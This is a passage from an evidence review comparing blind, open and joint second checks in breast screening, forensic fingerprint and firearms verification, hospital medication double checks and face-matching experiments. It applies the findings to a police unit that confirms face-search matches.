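The sensitivities are comparable only within a row, because the English study followed women for three years and the Dutch one for two. Under simulated arbitration, blind reading in the Dutch study led to slightly fewer recalls than open reading, and a higher share of the recalled women had cancer, as in the English study. Blind reading still found somewhat more cancers, but the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Arbitration by the third reader also removed most of the gain from blinding. Blind reading with arbitration found 76.0 percent of cancers, about the same as open reading without it.

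A programme can also apply different rules to different disagreements. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues considered sending a third reader only the low-suspicion disagreements, where the reader who wants a recall sees something that needs more imaging but looks unlikely to be cancer. They found that this lowered the recall rate without lowering detection or sensitivity.

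Second readers also seem to have behaved differently in the two countries. English second readers recalled the same share of the women whom the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see that decision. Dutch second readers presumably recalled more of these women when they were blind, since the Dutch rule gave them no other way to raise the recall rate. The rule may also explain the difference. A Dutch reader who overruled a colleague's "normal" sent the woman to hospital on one person's judgement, while an English reader only sent the case to arbitration. Dissent was therefore a bigger step for Dutch readers, and seeing a "normal" may have discouraged them more. Neither study tested this idea.

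A face search unit that requires two confirmations uses the opposite rule to the Dutch programme. In such a unit, the second examiner's decision matters only if the first examiner confirms a match, so the Dutch gain in sensitivity does not carry over. The English finding may carry over if examiners who check a machine's matches are drawn towards a colleague's "match" as radiologists are towards a recall.

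The gain from blinding could be small, though. Suppose that seeing the first examiner's "match" makes the second examiner 5.6 percentage points more likely to confirm it, the same as the gap in England. Of the 830 confirmed matches, an otherwise independent second examiner would then pass about one more false match and lose 45 fewer true ones than a blind examiner would. A unit that drops every disputed match would therefore lose 45 more true matches by blinding to stop about one false one, but a unit that sends disputes to a third examiner would recover most of the true matches. This assumes the effect is equally strong for true and false matches. If examiners hesitate more over lookalikes and so rely more on a colleague's opinion there, blinding would stop more false matches than this.

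Blind second readers' errors can also be far from independent of the first readers' errors. Coolen and colleagues followed 99,013 Dutch screens that two radiologists had read blind, either of whom could recall the patient. Second readers added 612 recalls, which found 82 more cancers and produced 530 false alarms. Doctors found 866 cancers at screening or before the next screen, and first readers had missed 250 of them. If second readers had detected those 250 at the first readers' overall rate, they would have caught about 178. They missed 67 percent of them, while first readers missed about 29 percent of all cancers.

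On the nuclear handbook's scale, this is a d of about 0.54, slightly above high dependence. The figure is probably too high, because some of the cancers that appeared later would not have been visible to anyone at the time. Although its blind readers were not fully independent, the southern Dutch region replaced open reading with blind reading in 2015, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*.

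### Why more disagreement does not mean more accuracy

Blinding has had a much larger effect on disagreement in firearms work. Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) studied peer review in Dutch casework, where one examiner compares bullets or cartridge cases and a second reviews the conclusion. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, the two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3 percent of conclusions under blind review and 12.5 percent under open review. When the two discussed the case, the more senior examiner's conclusion was more likely to prevail.

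If the cases in the two groups were equally difficult, reviewers in the open group agreed with about 30 in every 100 conclusions only because they had seen the first opinion. A second examiner's confirmation after an open review would therefore be weaker evidence in court than it appears.

The figures do not show that blind review made the conclusions more accurate, because blinding can raise the rate of disagreement in two ways. A reviewer who sees the first decision may adopt a colleague's mistake, which blinding would expose. But the reviewer may also start with a wrong impression and then adopt the colleague's correct answer, in which case blinding only adds a wrong opinion to a right one. A reviewer who chose between "match" and "no match" by tossing a coin would be useless, yet would disagree with the first examiner half the time, more often than the blind reviewers in this study.

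In the face search example, 162 of the 194 disagreements between two independent examiners concern true matches, so a manager who judged the check by the number of disagreements would be counting mostly false alarms. The Dutch firearms figures also include disagreements about the strength of the evidence, so in some disputes both examiners may have thought that the same gun had fired the bullets.

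Telling useful disagreements from useless ones requires knowing the right answer. In breast screening, biopsies and cancers that appear later provide it, so Cooper and colleagues could calculate sensitivity. Firearms laboratories usually have nothing similar. An article on firearms examination in the online magazine Undark (2026) quotes the view that measuring accuracy in real cases is very difficult, if not impossible, because nobody knows the truth. In another summary of the Dutch study, the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services accordingly concludes only that blind review "may reduce the probability of bias".

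### Fingerprints and the cost of blinding

The fingerprint test by Ulery and colleagues did have known answers, and it is the closest of these studies to a check of automated output. Its non-matching pairs came from difficult searches of an FBI database of more than 58 million people, so the wrong candidates were lookalikes that software had selected. Examiners made the six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, and no two examiners made the same error. On one of the falsely identified pairs, one of 30 examiners declared a match and 24 correctly excluded it. Ulery and colleagues infer that routine blind verification would have caught all six errors.

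Wrong exclusions were much more common. Examiners excluded 7.5 percent of the pairs that did match, and 85 percent of them did so at least once. The researchers estimated that a second examiner working independently would have caught most of these errors too, but some pairs misled almost everyone. In one pair with a badly distorted known print, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the right finger. If one of those 15 had made the first decision and one of the other 17 had verified it blind, the verifier would have had an 82 percent chance of repeating the mistake.

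These results describe what a blind verifier could do under test conditions, in which the examiners knew they were in a study. No examiner verified a colleague's work. The study also had no open condition, and an open verifier might have caught the same six false identifications. Six is also too few to show how often two examiners would make the same false identification in a larger set of cases.

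The first drawback is the number of checks. In the same test, 36.5 percent of comparisons ended in an identification. A laboratory with that mix of cases that now verifies only identifications would need about 2.7 times as many verifications to cover every conclusion. The ratio in real casework will depend on how many of the prints match. It could be far higher in a face search, because the software returns a list of candidates and the examiner rejects most or all of them.

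Each blind check may also take longer, because the verifier has to repeat the analysis without the first examiner's marks as a guide. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on a separate question, whether a blind verifier also works harder. During its six months of blind verification, the US Army laboratory set out to measure the time taken and the rate of conflicting conclusions, and also noted how the examiners got on with each other. Wortman's conference abstract mentions these results but gives no figures for any of them, so it shows only that a working laboratory can verify everything blind for half a year.

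The breast screening data cover disagreements between readers more than the reading itself. In England, the two readers disagreed on 3.57 percent of women under blind reading and 3.37 percent under open reading, so blind reading led to two more arbitrations per 1,000 women. The Scottish data suggest that the extra work could be greater where readers differ a lot. De Vries and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A pair of readers at 0.4 sent 36 more cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair at 0.8.

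The Dutch programme had no arbitration to pay for, so the burden fell on the women. For every 1,000 screened, blind reading found 0.9 more cancers and recalled 4.4 more women. It also led to more needle biopsies that found no cancer, and for ultrasound-guided biopsies the rate rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens. The radiologists' time was a small expense. Coolen and colleagues put the total cost of a Dutch screening examination at €66 in 2014, with less than a tenth going to the radiologists.

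Blinding also prevents second readers from learning from the first reader's opinion. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as open second readers, because seeing an experienced colleague's opinion would help train them. They add that this makes the reading less independent and may lower cancer detection. An organisation could get some of the training benefit by showing new readers the first opinion after they have recorded their own.

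OSAC's fingerprint subcommittee states in *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) that no complete, well-designed, published research compares blind with open verification. It calls blind verification "operationally costly" and considers it unclear whether the results are more accurate. It knows of one attempted comparison, by Grilli, Heinrich and Black in 2021, which remained unpublished and would not have answered every question.

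OSAC's documents recommend blind verification of fingerprints in several circumstances, but the fingerprint subcommittee acknowledges that it has no data to support the recommendation. If research showed that the benefit was worth the cost, the documents might require blind verification. The subcommittee ranks this question as a medium priority, while the firearms subcommittee ranks its own as high and also asks whether comparison algorithms could take part in blind verification. An algorithm that never received the examiner's conclusion would be blind to it, but it might still fail on the same damaged or unusual marks as the examiner.

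A good comparison would use cases with known answers, randomly assign examiners to blind or open checking, and record how long each check took. Ideally, the examiners would not know which cases were tests. Ulery and colleagues think this is nearly infeasible for laboratories that handle physical evidence, but possible where casework is fully electronic. Face searches usually start from digital images, so a police unit could run such a test more easily than a fingerprint laboratory.

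## Open sequential verification: showing the first decision

In open sequential verification, the second examiner receives the first examiner's unaltered file, including the decision. Nobody has to remove information from the file beforehand or compare two records afterwards, so the design takes less work than blind verification.

The unit still has to decide how much of the first examiner's work to pass on, from a bare verdict to a full set of marks and reasons, and what the second signature means. "I compared the faces and reached the same conclusion" is a much stronger statement than "I read my colleague's notes and saw nothing wrong with them". A unit that wants the stronger statement should ask the second examiner to write down which features they compared, and should keep that note separate from the first examiner's.

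Many checks involve searching one image instead of comparing two. In these checks, the second checker can accept a colleague's mark, remove it or add a new one. A second checker who looks only at the marked spots could correct every false alarm but would find no misses, because finding them requires searching the unmarked area, which is usually most of the image.

### Copying the answer and looking less

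Seeing the first decision can anchor the second checker's judgement, and it can also lead the checker to examine less. A unit could detect skimming by logging how long people spend on each file, but it could not detect anchoring this way, because an examiner may study a file for several minutes and still be swayed by the first decision.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect of skimming. Suppose the second examiner in the running example signs a quarter of the files without looking and judges the rest as a fully independent examiner would. The first examiner has confirmed 20 false matches. The second passes the 5 in the unread files and wrongly confirms 20 percent of the other 15, so 8 get through instead of 4. The unit also loses fewer true matches, 151 instead of 171, because the second examiner doesn't reject any in the unread files.

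This corresponds to a d of 0.25 in the nuclear handbook's terms. In this model, d is the share of files that the second examiner signs unread, so the handbook's advice to assume high dependence for routine checks amounts to assuming that the second examiner signs half the files unread. Real examiners probably skim many files instead of skipping some entirely, but the effect on the errors can be the same.

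### When the second checker has other work to do

Cymek and Manzey (2022), in *Sequential human redundancy*, measured how much people look at when they check. Their participants did three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was to check the quality of the chemicals. Some did this check alone, and others did it as the first or second person in a pair. The first person's alerts applied to the whole product and didn't show which measurement was off, so the second person had to go through all the measurements to verify an alert. The participants judged the chemicals and a colleague's ratings, and no machine proposed an answer.

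Cymek and colleagues ran one blind and one open experiment. In the blind experiment, the second person did not see the first person's ratings, and neither person reduced their effort. In the open experiment, the second person saw the ratings of a partner who made almost no errors. The researchers report that these second checkers checked less and less often as they learned how good the partner was, and caught fewer of the defects the partner had overlooked than people working alone did. As the researchers had predicted, first checkers kept up their effort because they knew a colleague would see their ratings.

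The second checkers put less effort into the check, but Cymek notes that they put no more effort into the parallel task for which they alone were responsible. This counts against the explanation that they sensibly moved their effort to work that needed it more.

Pairs still did better than individuals in both experiments, checking more chemicals and detecting more defects, so the open check kept part of its value. This agrees with Swain and Guttmann's view that a second check is usually worth having even when the two people are far from independent.

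### When searching is the only task

Cymek then tested whether people also make less effort when they have no other task, using the search for a rare letter E among Fs described earlier. The images appeared slightly blurred, and volunteers sharpened a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it. This let her record how much of each image they inspected and for how long. Each person saw 320 images containing 36 targets, nine in each of four blocks. A coloured frame appeared if they took too long, but they could keep searching.

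In the blind experiment, with 60 volunteers, people working alone found 39.8 percent of the targets and pairs found 70.9 percent. A pair got credit for a target if either member marked it. Pairs spent a combined 15.3 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 for people working alone, and raised 3.0 false alarms per session, compared with 1.6. Neither the first nor the second inspectors put in less effort than people working alone.

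The pairs did slightly better than two independent people performing at the lone inspectors' rate, who would together have found about 64 percent, because the paired inspectors individually found more targets. First inspectors found 49.7 percent and second inspectors 45.6 percent, both above the lone inspectors' rate, though chance could explain these differences. Two independent people with those rates would have found about 73 percent, a little more than the pairs did. The gap gives a d of about 0.07, between low and moderate dependence. Since the partners exchanged nothing, the dependence presumably came from some targets being harder to spot than others.

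The open experiment, with 57 new volunteers, is harder to interpret because Cymek scripted the first inspector's marks. Every second inspector saw the same marks and believed they came from a partner. In the first three blocks, the marks covered every target and nothing else. The last block had nine targets but no marks.

Scripting a flawless partner made social loafing as likely as possible. In blocks where every target was marked, second inspectors had nothing left to find, so the study could measure a drop in effort but not its consequences. The nine unmarked targets tested whether second inspectors would still catch errors when a normally reliable colleague became tired or distracted.

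| Open experiment | Alone | First inspectors | Second inspectors | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Share of image inspected | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Targets found in the last block (of 9) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| False alarms per session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms. They also found about a quarter fewer of the nine targets, but in groups of 19 people chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The study could reliably detect only large differences between groups, so second inspectors may still have been worse at finding targets. Their effort did not collapse as it had in the chemical plant, and was close to that of people working alone.

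The last block may have been an easy test because nine targets in a row went unmarked after three blocks of perfect marks, and the second inspectors seem to have noticed. They inspected slightly more of each image in that block, while the other groups inspected less as they tired. Someone whose colleague misses one item in a normal week would get no such warning.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how strongly a false positive influences a second inspector. The scripted partner never wrongly marked a spot, so the only errors second inspectors saw were missing marks. In the face search, the first examiner's error would be to declare two strangers the same man.

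The figures for pairs also need care, because Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining the records of first and second inspectors. This did not distort the blind experiment's results, since partners would have exchanged no information anyway. In the open experiment, however, the second inspectors had adapted to a flawless partner, and Cymek combined their finds with those of real first inspectors, who found fewer than half of the targets. The result of 6.1 targets out of nine is therefore not what a real open pair would have achieved. A second inspector who received those real marks might have noticed the gaps early and tried harder, a possibility Cymek suggests testing.

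The pairs' false alarms are probably too high for the same reason. The total of 4.3 includes all of the first inspectors' wrong marks, some of which a real second inspector could have removed. The 0.4 for second inspectors covers only the wrong marks they added themselves. Cymek thinks they had become more conservative, marking a spot only when they were sure. That would reduce unnecessary follow-up, but they would also tend to miss doubtful cases that turn out to be real.

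### Why the two sets of results differ

Cymek's main explanation for the difference is workload. People in the chemical plant task had other work to do at the same time, and trusting a reliable colleague was an easy way to cope, whereas people in the letter search had no other task. She cites earlier research which found that people working with a technological partner also reduce their effort more when they are busy.

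Cymek expected the marks in the letter search to encourage more shortcuts than the general alerts in the chemical plant. But only one image in ten contained a target, so the marks could save time only on those images unless the second inspector also trusted the absence of marks on the rest. The search was also hard, and people loaf less on hard tasks, where they feel their own contribution matters.

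The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to workload. Cymek proposes running the same task with and without the side tasks. Until someone does, a manager should probably give more weight to the chemical plant results if the second examiner has other duties, such as answering phones, and to the letter search results if the second examiner only checks.

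Second inspectors gave an average-effort rating of 5.2 on a seven-point scale when asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, and first inspectors gave 6.1. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Cymek takes it as a sign that second inspectors consciously chose to do less, which she calls a "quick-check mentality", and that the drop was not an unconscious effect of being in a team. She suggests giving people feedback on their performance or making each person accountable for the result. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which covers two people watching automation at the same time, people who expected individual feedback did not slacken.

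### How good the first checker seems to be

How reliable the first checker appears may influence the second checker's effort more than anything else. In an experiment Cymek describes, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people review a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. Second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors than people working alone when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. People did all the work, one task at a time, so loafing does not require a heavy workload.

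Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied a similar setting, in which participants searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks, pores and other flaws. In one experiment, people who believed that a colleague would inspect the same images after them worked as hard as people inspecting alone. This is reassuring, because first checkers might have made less effort if they expected someone else to catch what they missed.

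The other experiment concerned second checkers. Bertović told one group that the first inspector was highly experienced, and told another group only that they were working with someone else. She expected the praise to make people relax, but reports that the group that heard it performed better. Cymek, summarising the same experiment, reports no difference in detection between the two groups.

Cymek's explanation is that the first inspector had found only 66 percent of the flaws. Both groups could see that their colleague had missed flaws, and this influenced them more than what the experimenter had told them about the colleague's experience. They therefore knew that their own checks were useful. In the open letter search, by contrast, the scripted partner had made no mistakes for three blocks.

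These findings suggest that a better first examiner may not reduce errors in open checking, because the second examiner may trust that person more and check less carefully. Suppose a unit receives 100 false matches. The first examiner wrongly confirms 20 of them, and the second, working carefully, wrongly confirms 20 percent of those, so 4 get through. The unit then replaces the first examiner with one who wrongly confirms only 10. If the second examiner comes to trust this person and wrongly confirms 40 percent of those 10, 4 still get through.

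It is unclear how a face examiner would form an opinion of a colleague's reliability. Bertović's inspectors could look at an unmarked crack and see that the colleague had missed it. In a face search, the unit often never learns the true answer, so an examiner who disagrees with a colleague's "match" cannot tell which of them is wrong. Reputation and seniority may therefore matter more there than they did in her experiment. In the Scottish breast-screening data, second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, which fits this idea, but nobody has tested it on face examiners as Bertović did on inspectors.

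### Telling a verifier the expected conclusion

A fingerprint verifier compares two prints that someone else has already chosen and compared, which leaves less to search and more room for the first opinion to influence the judgement. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested this with fingerprint specialists in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*. A control group received only the prints. A "low bias" group also received a report that prompted a conclusion. A "high bias" group received conclusions and case details from an internationally recognised fingerprint expert, and the researchers deceived them into believing that the case and the conclusions were his.

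Specialists who had received a conclusion gave fewer definitive answers and fewer wrong answers than the control group. Langenburg and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with laypeople, who were more easily influenced and tended to make wrong judgements, especially when the prompt pointed to the wrong answer.

The specialists' result favors open verification more than most people would expect, though part of it may be due to their caution. An examiner who says "inconclusive" more often has fewer chances to be wrong, so making fewer errors does not prove greater skill at comparing fingerprints. In a face search that requires two confirmations, an inconclusive second opinion stops the match just as a rejection would. If knowing the first decision makes second examiners hesitate, an open check could lose true matches that copying the first decision would have kept.

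The specialists also knew they were taking part in a study, and receiving a famous colleague's opinion may have made some of them wary. In casework, reviewers routinely receive the first opinion. Reviewers in the Dutch firearms study, who worked on real cases, disagreed far less often when they could see the first conclusion, which looks more like they were copying it than being cautious about it.

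The contrast with laypeople suggests that training protects a verifier, but face examiners are hard to place between the two groups because some have long training in comparing faces and others are investigators who do the work alongside other duties. The fingerprint verifiers in this experiment received a human conclusion, whereas a face examiner who opens a colleague's file sees both the colleague's "match" and the software's choice of candidate. The two may be more persuasive together than either alone.

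### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine independently, but in practice the second nurse usually knows the first nurse's answer. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines and found that they did more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only about 1 percent of those checks were independent. In almost all the others, the first nurse had primed the second by sharing information that could influence the check. The consultancy Human Reliability's guide *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024) makes the same distinction between independent and primed checks.

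Nurses on that ward signed for almost every required check but almost never followed the rule as written. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies including this one, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a documented check is not necessarily an independent or attentive one. In the observational studies they cite, nurses performed the required check for between about half and nearly all doses. Researchers often counted a check as done if the paperwork recorded it.

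Westbrook and colleagues found no significant reduction in errors from primed checks, but their study could have missed a modest benefit. The nurses carried out more than nine in ten of the required checks, which left few unchecked doses for comparison. Those unchecked doses may also have been safer to begin with. In a qualitative study that Zhao and colleagues describe, nurses said they skipped the second check when the risk seemed low or when they felt confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy. Only about 1 percent of the checks in Westbrook's study were independent, so it could not show whether independent checks would have worked better.

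The rest of the hospital evidence is mixed. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two people checking and 2.98 with one. That is a reduction of 29 percent, or one error prevented for roughly every 1,160 medicines. If each second check took one minute, preventing one error would take about 19 hours of nursing time. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the effect was large enough to matter clinically. A later review, summarised by Zhao and colleagues, identified three good-quality studies. One found significantly fewer errors with double checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

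Checks become open partly for practical reasons. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (2024), Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England. The rooms meant for preparing medicines were too small, and in one of them a computer on a trolley took up the space of one person. Nurses therefore did most of the preparation at the nurses' station, amid phone calls, doorbells and questions from parents. Formal checks did not fit the way the staff worked. Under these conditions, asking a colleague to glance at a syringe is the check that nurses can manage.

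Zhao and colleagues report that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation, and that two checkers may each leave the responsibility to the other. An open check makes it hard for a junior nurse to disagree, because doing so means contradicting a senior colleague whose answer is already known. In a blind check, the junior nurse writes down a number before learning whether it differs from the senior nurse's.

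Four of the 14 studies tried to make nurses check more consistently, with measures such as reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record who checked what. They reported improvements, but Zhao and colleagues judge the evaluations limited and inconsistent. If a ward records a primed check as a completed one, a campaign that makes checking more consistent may only produce more primed checks. Zhao and colleagues recommend defining what an independent check is, requiring it for higher-risk situations, and giving nurses the staff and time to do it. All of this concerns nurses checking a colleague's work, but the same nurses would handle a calculator's dose in the same crowded rooms.

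### What open checking does better

The usual argument for showing the first decision is that it saves time, since the second checker does not have to start again. In the letter search, it made the second inspector faster but not the pair. Open pairs spent 16.0 seconds on each image and blind pairs 15.3, because first inspectors took longer when they knew that a partner would see their marks. The two figures come from different groups of volunteers, so the small difference means little. But they show that a manager who times only the second checker may overestimate the saving.

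The extra care taken by first inspectors could be an advantage. In Cymek's study, they spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Cymek suggests that the prospect of being evaluated may make people work harder than they would alone. A blind design removes that incentive if the first examiner never learns the result of the comparison. A coordinator can restore some of it by telling both examiners the result afterwards.

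Marks also direct attention. Where targets are small or faint, a second checker who sees a colleague's circle will examine a spot they might otherwise have passed over, and can then confirm or remove the mark. This helps most when false alarms have serious consequences, as when each mark leads to a biopsy or an arrest. It helps much less with misses, for the reason given at the start of this section. Cymek considers second checks in general most useful where individuals perform poorly, misses are much worse than false alarms, and nobody has competing tasks.

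Open checking may also suit training, as the Scottish breast-screening researchers suggested. Cymek would have trainee screeners repeat inspections done by someone who is fairly reliable but makes some mistakes. Trainees would learn where to look from the many correct marks, and would see from the occasional missed target that their own search matters. With a perfect partner, they would learn that they had nothing to add, and they would pick up bad habits from a poor partner's marks.

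The strongest argument for openness is probably that a reviewer can examine the first examiner's reasons. These experiments did not test that, because they measured only time, marks and conclusions. Suppose the first examiner lists a pale line on the left cheek as the feature that decided the match. A colleague who has seen other stills from the same shop might recognise the line as a scratch on the camera's cover, which appears on every customer's face. The match would then lose its main support, though the two men could still be the same person. If a blind examiner had confirmed the match from the jaw and ears, nobody would have noticed the mistake unless the coordinator compared the reasons as well as the decisions.

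Unlike a blind examiner working from clean copies, an open reviewer can also see whether the first examiner skipped a step, used the wrong photograph of the candidate or wrote a conclusion stronger than the notes justify. However, a well-written argument for a wrong answer may sway the reviewer more than the word "match" alone would, and it is unclear whether reviewers catch more errors in the first examiner's reasoning than they adopt. Having the second examiner record a decision before opening the file reduces this risk but takes longer than a blind or open check alone, so a unit might reserve it for matches that could lead to an arrest.

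## Joint checking, consensus and arbitration

When two face examiners agree on a match, the "consensus" recorded in the file may refer to either of two procedures. In a *joint check*, they make one decision together, and there is no record of what either would have decided alone. In a *consensus discussion*, each examiner records a judgement first, and then they discuss the case, usually because their judgements differ. The unit therefore has two separate judgements that it can compare, average or pass to somebody else.

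Researchers also use words such as "collaboration" for both procedures, so a result about one can easily end up as advice about the other.

### Checking together from the start

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, compared joint checks with separate ones. Their 198 participants worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently identified these trains more accurately than pairs who collaborated. Participants also did better when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Interruptions had no measurable effect.

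The abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size, so a manager cannot use it to estimate how many more errors a joint check would let through. The task is also closer to monitoring a display than to judging a match that software has proposed. The difference may arise because two people talking at one screen tend to look at the same place and because talking takes time away from looking, but this is a guess.

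The same research group had already found little evidence that a second person helps outside hospitals. For *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (2023), McMullan, Urwin and colleagues found only nine studies: two in aviation, three in chemical manufacturing and four on proofreading or visual search. In all nine, two people were no better than one at detecting errors. Most of the studies were of fair quality, and all examined people checking other people's work or raw material.

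Other studies have found a benefit. Cymek's pairs found more targets than people working alone, and Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton (2018), in *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, analysed more than 800,000 mammograms and found that a second reader led to more detected cancers and fewer recalls. A small study can easily fail to detect a modest benefit, so the nine null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that adding a person to a check improves it.

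Face matching is one task in which joint checks clearly beat one person. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, asked students whether two photographs showed the same person, with no software suggesting an answer. Some students worked alone, and others worked in pairs, discussing the photographs at a shared screen until they agreed. The pairs were significantly more accurate. Students who gave their answers aloud to an experimenter did no better than those alone in the room, so company alone did not produce the gain.

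Dowsett and Burton then asked whether the pairs were only as good as their better member. In one experiment, 18 pairs scored 93.9 percent together, and their better members had scored 90.6 percent alone, a difference that could be due to chance. With harder photographs, the pairs scored 86.7 percent and their better members 80.6 percent. The pairs made nearly a third fewer errors, a significant difference. The easier test had probably left the better students too little room to improve.

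These results are compatible with the rail experiment, because a joint check can do better than one person and still do worse than two people working separately. Dowsett and Burton did not test that comparison, but Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues did in *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification* (2018). Their participants rated pairs of faces on a five-point scale, from certain that they showed the same person to certain that they did not. According to Medical Xpress (2018), each person judged half of the faces alone and half with a partner. The researchers also averaged the ratings of people who had worked alone, to create pairs whose members had not conferred.

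Pairs were more accurate than individuals, whether they discussed their answers or had their separate answers averaged, and neither method was better than the other. Averaging also extends easily to larger groups, and accuracy came close to perfect when Jeckeln and colleagues combined the judgements of eight people. In *Face matching as a majority* (2025), Kramer and Javorková compared several ways of combining separate judgements on three face-matching tests and found that taking the answer most people chose worked best.

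A unit that wants to pool two examiners' judgements without discussion has to ask how sure each examiner is. If both answer only "match" or "no match", a disagreement is a tie, and averaging cannot break it.

Unlike averaging, a joint check can improve the weaker partner's later work. In two of Dowsett and Burton's experiments, the weaker partners did better alone after working in a pair than they had before, while the stronger partners stayed about the same. A control group that did three rounds alone showed no improvement, even among its weaker members. The control group had only 18 people, but the result suggests that people learn something from working with a better colleague that they do not learn from practice alone. Joint checks may therefore be more useful for training examiners than for checking live cases.

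### When discussion beats the better partner

The best-known experiments on pairs used consensus discussions. *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes the procedure of the original study. Two people sat at separate screens in a dark room and saw two displays of six striped patches, each for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly stronger contrast. Each person pressed a button to choose a display. They moved on if they chose the same one, and otherwise talked for as long as they liked and agreed on an answer.

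Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues found in *Optimally interacting minds* (2010) that pairs who were nearly equally good at a visual task did better than either member alone, provided they could talk freely. This held even when nobody told them whether their answers were right. But when one partner saw much better than the other, the pair did worse than the better partner alone.

Their explanation is that the partners exchange confidence. Each person knows how strong an impression they had relative to their own usual uncertainty, and the pair follows whoever is surer. If *s₁* and *s₂* measure the two partners' sensitivity, meaning how well they tell small differences in contrast apart, the model predicts

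*pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2*

Two equally sensitive partners gain about 41 percent in sensitivity over either one alone. If the weaker partner has a quarter of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair does about 12 percent worse than the stronger partner alone. The pair breaks even when the weaker partner has about 41 percent of the stronger one's sensitivity. Pairs lose sensitivity because "I'm very sure" from a poor observer counts as much as "I'm very sure" from a good one. A pair that weighted each partner's impressions by how good that partner was would in theory never do worse than the better partner.

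The prediction also held when partners communicated by touch. In *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2019), 14 pairs whose weaker member had more than 40 percent of the stronger member's sensitivity did better than that stronger member alone, while five less evenly matched pairs did worse than their stronger member. The pairs took about 3 seconds to reach a joint decision, compared with about 14 seconds for pairs who talked in the earlier experiments.

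A rule can replace the conversation. In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) took records from 29 pairs of men who had each given an answer and a confidence rating, then settled their disagreements together. They calculated what would have happened if every pair had adopted the more confident answer. For partners of similar ability, the rule did as well as the real joint decisions. For partners of different ability, the real decisions were better, because the pairs tended to side with the partner whose confidence ratings were a better guide to being right.

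Half of the pairs in these records could discuss their disagreements, while the others could only see each other's answers and ratings. Bang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, so in this task talking had no detectable benefit beyond seeing a partner's rating.

Face examiners seldom get the feedback that let these participants learn whose confidence to trust. Even in the laboratory, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Bang and colleagues' figures imply that when a participant's confidence differed between a right answer and a wrong one, it was higher for the right one only about 58 percent of the time. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025), which likewise paired people's records afterwards, reports that following the more confident partner helped most when the pair's confidence tracked their accuracy well.

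Some items make people confidently wrong. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites work by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and did worse than individuals. The lookalikes that a face search returns are likely to include such items. If most examiners feel sure that two strangers are the same man, then when two examiners disagree, the more confident one is probably wrong.

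### When talk adds information

In the contrast experiments, the displays disappeared before the partners spoke, so the partners could share only how sure they felt. Dowsett and Burton point out that their participants could still see the faces while they talked, and could discuss the images as well as their confidence, but the researchers could not tell which kind of discussion had helped. *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026), a modelling paper, treats it as an open question, even for the contrast task, whether partners only combine two finished judgements or keep judging while they talk.

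The distinction matters for a face unit. Suppose one examiner says, "His left earlobe is attached and the candidate's isn't," and the other looks again and confirms it. The second examiner has learned something about the evidence. If the first examiner says, "I've done this for fifteen years and I'm certain," the second has learned only how confident the first one is. Either remark may change the second examiner's mind, and the file will show the same agreed decision in both cases.

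Discussion helps most when people can check one another's reasons, as a panel run by the research organisation RAND shows. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, gave 12 scientists an invented burglary case and asked them for the probability that the defendant had used a particular stairwell. Each scientist first answered alone and explained their reasoning. They then exchanged answers and explanations electronically, without knowing who else was taking part. After two rounds, all 12 had the correct answer.

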